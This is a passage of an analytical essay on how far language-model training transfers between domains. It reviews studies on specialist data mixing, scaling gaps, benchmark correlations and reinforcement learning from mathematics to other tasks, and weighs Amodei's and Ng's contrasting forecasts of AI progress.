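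Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples improved it by about the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a finch raised accuracy by ten points, the next ten points would take another 9,000 pictures, and the ten after that another 90,000.

If models learned to recognise a finch mostly from other birds, accuracy would hardly depend on the number of finch images, and the line would be nearly flat. The line's actual slope is therefore evidence that the private part matters even for concepts with a lot in common. The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and trained a model on the rest, and also in a separate experiment with entirely artificial images and captions. This suggests that the trend doesn't arise simply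 because common concepts have more training images that closely match the test images.

The line doesn't measure how much transfer there is, because the models might have done far worse on finches if they hadn't trained on any other birds. It also comes mainly from comparing different concepts, and some rare ones may be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to their rarity. Like the trivia results, the numbers are historical, since the models are several generations old. The models also work with images, so their slopes may not apply to current language models.

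The study's findings about the data are probably more durable. In all five datasets, a few concepts were very common and most were rare, and the rare concepts were largely the same in each. Collecting another general dataset from the web would therefore add few pictures of the rare finch, unless somebody deliberately looked for them.

### Domains with their own rules

Some domains have their own rules as well as their own facts. Written music and formal proofs are examples because their notation rarely appears in ordinary text. Barnett's cat genome looks like another example, but it was too unpredictable for us to learn much about transfer from it.

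In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) collected 300 million tokens each of music notation, chemistry text and mathematical proofs. They pretrained some 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text and used the specialist data only for fine-tuning. For others, they also mixed the specialist data into pretraining, at up to 5 per cent of the tokens, before the same fine-tuning. At 5 per cent, the model went through the specialist data about 33 times during pretraining.

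| Domain | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | General pretraining needed to match 200 billion tokens without mixing | Share of the gap to a general 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 114 billion tokens | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion tokens | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion tokens | 23% |

The numbers in the third column include the specialist data. For proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model that was trained on the specialist data early did better than a 3-billion-parameter general model, even after the larger model was fine-tuned on the same proofs.

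Early mixing helped least with chemistry. Baek and colleagues think this is because web text already contains a lot of it. They tested this by training models to translate from English to Japanese. When they cut the share of Japanese in the general text from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the benefit of seeing translated sentences early rose from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. The domain's own data mattered more when the general data was less relevant. But it is hard to tell in advance which domains web text covers badly. Different standard measures of text similarity placed different domains closest to web text, and none of them ranked the three domains correctly by how much they benefited.

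These differences in loss are small, and the research comes from DatologyAI, a company that curates training data and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The main comparison also used at least 95 per cent general text in pretraining, so it doesn't show how a model trained only on music would have done.

General text unexpectedly let the model reuse specialist data many more times. When fine-tuned on specialist data alone, the model began to overfit after about five passes, improving on examples it had seen while getting worse at new ones. When web text was mixed in, it could go through the same data dozens of times. The web text seems to have kept the model from memorising the music, even though little of it was about music. This benefit doesn't require the two domains to share any patterns.

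Developers most need to repeat data when a domain has little of it, but that is also when repetition stops helping soonest. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, mixing the music into pretraining from the start eventually gave worse results than saving it for fine-tuning. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even then.

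### Which gaps close with scale

If rare domains have a large private part, larger training runs could leave them further and further behind. Held and colleagues looked for this by training 255 models on three datasets with different amounts of computing power. They compared the loss on one group of texts with the loss on a reference group, and fitted the ratio as

ratio = γ × F^Δβ

F is the amount of computing power, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the rates at which the two groups improve. As computing power grows, the gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

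Gaps between academic subjects narrowed as computing power increased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the smallest models trained on openly licensed text had a loss 29 per cent higher on the humanities than on science and mathematics. With a hundred times as much computing power, the difference was under 5 per cent. For models trained on a filtered web crawl, it fell from 21 to 12 per cent, even though Held and colleagues note that such crawls contain little good legal or philosophical text.

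Differences between regional kinds of English were less consistent. Models improved on all of them, but at different rates. Relative to American English, each tenfold increase in computing power produced a gain of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for Canadian English, almost no change for Singaporean English, a loss of 0.3 to 0.8 per cent for Nigerian English and a loss of 0.5 to 0.9 per cent for Sri Lankan English. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country when researchers collected the texts. Training can therefore improve a model in every domain while the gap between larger and smaller domains grows.

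The split between shared and private loss explains part of this. If a developer scales up the whole mixture without changing the shares, both parts shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between a rare domain's data term and a common one's stays constant. Similarly, Held and colleagues found that the gaps between the varieties hardly changed when they added data but kept the model the same size. The gaps did change when they made the model larger and kept the data the same, which the split can't explain because it has no term for model size. Perhaps the extra capacity went first to patterns in the more common varieties. All of this comes from small runs, and Chinchilla used nearly 6,000 times as much computing power as the largest of them.

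As a model gets better at predicting web text, further improvement should also help it less and less with advanced mathematics. Models learn common patterns first, and a raw web crawl has far more celebrity gossip, news and forum slang than advanced proofs. More and more of the model's progress therefore comes from patterns that have nothing to do with proofs.

According to this argument, models struggle with a narrow domain more because it is rare in the training data than because it is difficult. A good model often finds mathematical text easier to predict than a stranger's blog, because a proof follows a logical structure while the blog may mention anything. A developer can therefore make mathematics much easier for a model to learn by training it on a lot of mathematics. A model that becomes excellent at mathematics this way doesn't refute the argument, because it learned from mathematical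 text rather than from unrelated text such as gossip.

This argument is based on reasoning about how models learn, and the measurements are mixed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that as models improved on general text, each further improvement brought smaller gains on code but tended to bring larger gains on school science questions. School science is much more common on the web than advanced mathematics, which may explain the larger gains.

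### Specialists and general models

If private structure matters, a model that concentrates on one domain should beat a general model there. People who doubt this sometimes cite GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's model for financial text, but comparing the two can't settle the question. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or training data, which may include a great deal of financial text, and BloombergGPT also trained on general text. If GPT-4 does better on a financial test, the reason could be its size, fine-tuning or financial data, and none of these would show that training on other subjects helped.

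Code Llama, a family of programming models from Meta, provides better evidence for general training. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers started from Llama 2, a general model, and continued training it on code. It outperformed models that had specialised in code from the start. But the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, after training on 500 billion tokens of code, also matched a general Llama 2 model ten times its size. This suggests that general training prepares a model well for specialised training but is a poor substitute for it. These models also differed in size and data, so the comparison has some of the same problems as the one with GPT-4.

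Malaquias Junior and colleagues ran a more controlled test using Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, including 8.4 billion tokens about law, for a single pass. They trained the other set on only the legal text for seven passes, so both sets used the same amount of computing power. They then tested the models on recent Brazilian bar exams, measuring how much probability each model gave to the correct answer.

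The legal specialists did better than the general models at every size, and larger specialists reached their best results sooner. The specialist with 14 billion parameters reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens. The general model needed 4.3 times as many to reach its own best result, which was still worse. The researchers had expected larger models to benefit less from specialising, because a larger model has room for both law and everything else.

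These figures give an upper limit on the transfer rate. At its best point, the general model had seen about 54 billion tokens. If the legal pages were spread evenly through the data, about 8 billion of those were legal and 46 billion were not. The specialist did better with about 5 billion more legal tokens and none of the other text. On average, then, a token of other Portuguese text helped at most about a tenth as much as a token of legal text, even though the model had already seen nearly all of that extra legal text once. The limit is rough because it comes from one pair of models that had already learned a great deal from earlier training.

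To check whether the filter had simply selected better-written pages, which would help with any exam, the researchers tested the same models on Portuguese exams in other subjects. The general models did better on those. Models specialized in medicine and accounting beat the general models in their own fields, although the web text contained so little on either subject that the filter had to accept many pages only slightly related to it. The researchers found these trends using four model sizes and one source of text, and they don't claim that the trends hold everywhere.

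A larger general model can still outperform a smaller specialised one. In the experiments of Baek and colleagues, the general model with 3 billion parameters beat the 1-billion-parameter models trained early on music or chemistry, and did worse only on proofs. The larger model costs more to run but avoids the cost of specialised pretraining. The researchers estimate that the smaller model becomes cheaper after processing about a trillion tokens for its users, so an organisation that expects much less use may do better to fine-tune a general model.

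## What forecasts of AI progress assume about transfer

Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check a model's answers and researchers have years of scores to extrapolate. Most professional work has no such record. Suppose a forecaster sees models improve quickly at coding and concludes that they will soon handle inheritance disputes. That follows only if training on code makes a model better at law, or if developers collect legal data as they once collected code. Both assumptions lead to much the same forecast for domains that developers invest in, but only the first gives a reason to expect progress in domains they neglect.

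Dario Amodei's forecast depends partly on transfer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected models to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years. His remaining doubts were about shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would manage these tasks too, because he already saw them generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

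### One score for many benchmarks

The main statistical support for such forecasts is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that capture what is left. The first component, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted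 for about 97 per cent.

Ruan and colleagues also made the kind of inference that forecasters need. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. But those predictions depended heavily on programming ability, which they had already measured, so agent tasks weren't a very distant domain. The general component was also less general than its name suggests. When it rose, scores on GSM8K rose about seven times as much as scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

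Those models are now old, but newer data show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that the number of smaller factors researchers find alongside the general one depends as much on their rule for keeping a factor as on the data.

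The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures this general ability on a single scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It combines results from many benchmarks, so researchers can compare models released years apart even after the older tests have become too easy. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

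Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a single number does not capture. In the data behind the index, which then covered 39 benchmarks, the first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but were relatively weak at vision and at the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

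Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic focused on agentic coding and made no similar effort in advanced mathematics, so its models were not exceptional there. This is slight evidence against broad transfer, which should have made models that excel at coding excel at mathematics too. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current versions of Claude may have different strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using models with similar results, which may make the general component look stronger than it is.

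A single scale works partly because all the test-takers are language models. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of ability can fit both groups. The general factor therefore describes how abilities have tended to go together in the models developers have built so far, and doesn't show that the tasks require the same ability.

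### How scores can rise together without transfer

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once.

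Correlated scores don't show whether training on one domain improved the other. Suppose a developer trains three models of the same size, each with ten times as many mathematics problems and ten times as many legal cases as the one before. The models score 30, 50 and 70 on mathematics and 20, 35 and 50 on law. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and one component explains all the variation, even if the mathematics problems contributed nothing to the law scores.

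To find out, the developer could train a fourth model of the same size on the third model's mathematics problems and the first model's legal cases. If it scores 20 on law, the extra mathematics didn't help with law, but if it scores 35, the extra mathematics helped as much as ten times the legal data. Public benchmark tables rarely include a model like this, because developers seldom hold back data in one domain while adding it in another.

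Real models also differ in size and training compute. Within each model family that Ruan and colleagues studied, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. As nostalgebraist's early criticism of scaling implied, larger models can improve at everything without any transfer between domains. *One Capability or Many?* reviews work that found a correlation of about 0.6 between the general factor and the number of parameters across 591 models. Size therefore matters a great deal, but differences in data and training methods probably explain much of the rest of the variation.

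The wide range of release dates inflates the correlations further. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any two tests would rank such different models in the same order. Comparing models of similar age and computing power would be more informative, but there would be fewer of them, so each correlation would be less certain.

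### What a held-out domain could show

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general component. If they did, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what companies train on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a collection of famous benchmarks may make models look narrower than they are.

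*One Capability or Many?* compares how well different benchmarks predict models' scores on GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks. In most comparisons, benchmarks built around particular occupations predicted those scores as well as or better than generic ones. If one general ability were all that mattered, knowing how a model did on a particular occupation's tasks should add little. The comparison covered only ten models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

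Researchers get much stronger evidence when they control the training data. In reinforcement learning, they can do this with relatively little compute by training copies of one pretrained model on different domains and testing each copy on every domain.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on only about 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind. The third row leaves out ACPBench, a test of planning.

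| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without planning | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0. About two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7, possibly because it often failed to answer in the required form. Excluding the planning test, imitation brought almost no benefit to other reasoning, while reinforcement learning still added nearly ten points. That is good evidence of transfer from mathematics to subjects such as science and programming.

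Training by imitation on mathematics problems more than halved the model's average score on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The same problems helped or harmed performance in other domains depending on the training method, so a transfer rate is specific to a method as well as to a pair of domains.

Huan and colleagues traced the harm by comparing the trained models' word choices with the original model's. When they asked for a resignation email, the imitation model's choices had shifted at 158 tokens and the reinforcement model's at 14. Many of the imitation model's shifted tokens were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long mathematical solution. It seems to have picked up a style of deliberation and used it where it wasn't wanted. In an audit of more than 20 existing models, transfer was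 also generally better after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

Apparent transfer can partly reflect a change in how a model presents its answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 13 to 55 per cent after imitation training, largely because the model had learned to put its answer where the marking program could read it. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 65 per cent, and the paper attributes the real transfer to this stage. Counting the full 52-point rise as transfer would overestimate it about fivefold.

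### Domains that gained only from their own data

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six training domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and simulation, in which a model predicts what a program will do without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six.

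Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training examples came from other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with examples from the same domain. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped more on easier tests than on harder ones.

The contrast is clearest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0 out of 100 with 7 billion parameters and 0.5 with 32 billion. Guru, the family that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 39.4 and 45.2 at the same sizes. But the larger Open-Reasoner-Zero was better at mathematics, scoring 47.5 per cent on a competition exam against 34.9 for the larger Guru. A forecaster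 who extrapolated from its mathematics scores would have greatly overestimated its ability to solve logic puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost anything could make the models use that knowledge better. Their measurements of repeated attempts fit this explanation. With 64 attempts at each problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model did as well on the competition exam as the smaller Guru, so reinforcement learning had mostly made existing ability more reliable. But on zebra puzzles, it enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

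If that is right, much of the apparent transfer into mathematics depends on mathematical text in the model's earlier training data. Other researchers have improved Qwen's mathematics by training it with random or incorrect rewards, though the effect is often much weaker in other model families. Huan and colleagues also used a Qwen model, so some of the gains in both experiments may have little to do with the content of the other domain.

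Training on all six domains together did as well as or better than training on one. This is encouraging for general models, but the 15,000 examples from other domains were added to each domain's own 3,000 rather than replacing them. The experiment also didn't test for synergy between particular pairs of domains.

The larger training run also included something close to a held-out test. Guru had no training examples for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, or for LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks that includes some mathematics and coding. Broader training clearly helped in only one comparison, on LiveBench with 32 billion parameters, where Guru scored 34.3 and the two mathematics-focused models scored 28.8 and 28.3. On IFEval, Guru did no better than one of those models at that size. With 7 billion parameters, Guru scored 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench, slightly below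 the 39.6 and 19.8 of General-Reasoner, a model trained on a narrower range of mostly scientific questions.

Even within one domain, the choice of training examples affected transfer to other domains. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the score on the competition exam rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but on HumanEval, the programming test, it fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that transfer was uneven. Its figures are mathematical guarantees of minimum accuracy, which can differ substantially from actual scores. Training on mathematics raised the guarantee in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4.0 points. Training on other domains improved SQL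 little, and its guarantee never exceeded 13 per cent.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

None of this directly tests Amodei's claim about tasks whose answers a program can't check. The closest is *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), in which Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward separately. For some copies, the reward came from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. For others, it came from a separate model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response without access to a correct answer.

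MATH500 and HumanEval have checkable answers. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model judges responses to open-ended requests.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions in many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
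| Mathematics, preference reward | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, preference reward | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with checked answers greatly improved a model's open-ended conversation. On AlpacaEval 2 it produced about 45 per cent of the gain that chat training did, and on Arena-Hard about 71 per cent. So Amodei is right, at least for this model, that learning carries over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. But the same training did not improve scores on GPQA, even though science questions seem much more like mathematics than conversation does.

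More checkable data didn't close the rest of the gap. General-Reasoner used 46 times as many questions as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, but scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2, at 30.3. Drawing the checked questions from many subjects raised the score a little, to 35.1. Much larger gains came only when the reward came from human preferences and the prompts went beyond mathematics, with chat prompts bringing the largest gain.

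Chat training also improved performance on mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training did, and an analysis of mistakes on MATH500 attributed most of the improvement to better reasoning rather than better formatting. But the chat prompts covered several subjects, and the reward model had been trained on many human judgments, which may have taught it to recognise sound reasoning. Some of the apparent transfer from chat may therefore be knowledge that people supplied through the reward.

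### The case for general learning

The optimistic reading of these results is that reinforcement learning is still too narrow for us to see how far it generalises. Amodei compares its present state with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a fairly small, narrow collection of literary text, which didn't help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, roughly as if fitting a line.

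In his view, reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, has moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds training environments to reach the same kind of generalisation, without trying to cover every skill. If he is right, a broad programme would achieve more than the narrow experiments described above indicate, and new domains should become steadily easier to add.

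As an invented example, suppose a model needs 100,000 training tasks to reach a professional standard in the first domain, and each later domain takes 10 per cent fewer than the one before. The fiftieth domain then takes only about 570 tasks, and all fifty together take just under 1 million. With no transfer, they would take 5 million. A forecast that models will master new domains with little additional training depends on reductions of roughly this kind.

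The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it first appears. A broad web collection contains many kinds of text that GPT-1 never saw, so GPT-2's training data covered the domains of some tests that GPT-1's did not. Improvement on those tests could have come from data in their own domains. The house-price example is better evidence, since GPT-2 had presumably never seen that list, but web pages contain many tables in which one number rises with another.

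The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a different objection, asking why companies build environments to teach models particular programs such as Slack if models are close to learning new tasks on the fly. Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic, and that it wanted generalisation. That goal explains why a company might build varied environments, but not why it would need one for each popular office program.

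### The case for buying breadth piece by piece

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, gives the opposing account in a late 2025 letter in The Batch's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3, Runway's Interactive Worlds, Disney's Alliance With OpenAI*. He writes that the first language models were general because the public web covers so many subjects, but that progress takes more work now that developers have used nearly all of it. To improve a model in a particular programming language or a niche of finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data for that domain, then clean it, remove duplicates and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments for it to practise in.

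Ng calls this process "piecemeal". He points out that people practise far less than models do and still generalise to a far wider range of tasks. A model trained on the whole public web could still struggle to use simple websites reliably.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that models can do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If they are right, more text would help only if it added new kinds of task. The strong version of this view is hard to reconcile with the gains in conversation after mathematics training. A weaker version, that transfer occurs but is too small to replace a domain's own data, fits the results on zebra puzzles and tables well.

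Companies' spending on specialised data seems to support Ng's view. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's unusual profile is, but acknowledges that the data that companies buy may transfer well. A training environment for one accounting program might teach a model to check its entries and recover from mistakes, which would help with many other programs.

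A company would buy specialised data even if transfer were fairly strong. With a transfer rate of 0.1, an example from the target domain is worth ten from other domains, so it is the better purchase unless it costs more than ten times as much. Heavy spending on specialised data is therefore good evidence that data from other domains is a poor substitute, but it doesn't show that such data is useless. To find out how much data transfers, we would need to know how much each purchase improved domains for which the company bought nothing.

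Ng still expects progress to remain rapid, through piecemeal improvements and the limited generalisation that models do show. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to adding domains one at a time, but in a contingent world developers would have to pay for every gain, and broad improvement would last only as long as the investment did. A forecast based on this reading should depend more on spending and the supply of experts than on scores on mathematics tests.

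### Domains with little data and no automatic check

The two readings differ most over work with few written examples and no quick way to check an answer. Advice on a small country's inheritance law is one example. Few documents exist, many are private, and a mistake in a will may not be discovered for decades.

If breadth comes from general learning, a model's advice on a country's inheritance law should improve as its general score rises, even if developers collect no more wills for training. This improvement might lag behind improvement in coding, but the lag should shrink. Any remaining gap should close after a lawyer corrects a few examples, and each new country should need fewer corrections than the last.

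If developers make models broadly capable by paying for training data one domain at a time, the legal advice should become more fluent and better organised but still contain mistakes about the country's own rules. It should improve sharply once somebody pays local lawyers to write examples and judge answers, but this should do little to improve advice on other countries' laws. If too few lawyers are available at any price, or nobody thinks the market justifies the expense, the mistakes should persist however good models become at mathematics.

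Current experiments suggest an outcome in between. Habits of careful reasoning seem to carry over, as they did from mathematics to conversation, but knowledge specific to a rare domain, such as the rules of a particular legal system, has to come from that domain, through training or from documents in the prompt. Transfer to open-ended conversation is also much easier than transfer to inheritance law, because pretraining data contain vast amounts of conversation and ordinary people can judge the answers. The 45 and 71 per cent that Yin and colleagues' results imply are therefore probably too high for specialised professional work.

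A developer could test the readings by recording how many examples a model needs to reach a fixed standard in each new domain. That number should fall steeply as domains are added if learning is general, and stay roughly level if it isn't. The domains would have to be similar in difficulty and added in random order, since companies normally start with the easiest and most profitable. Large AI companies may already have the records to estimate this trend, but the published experiments cover too few domains to show it.
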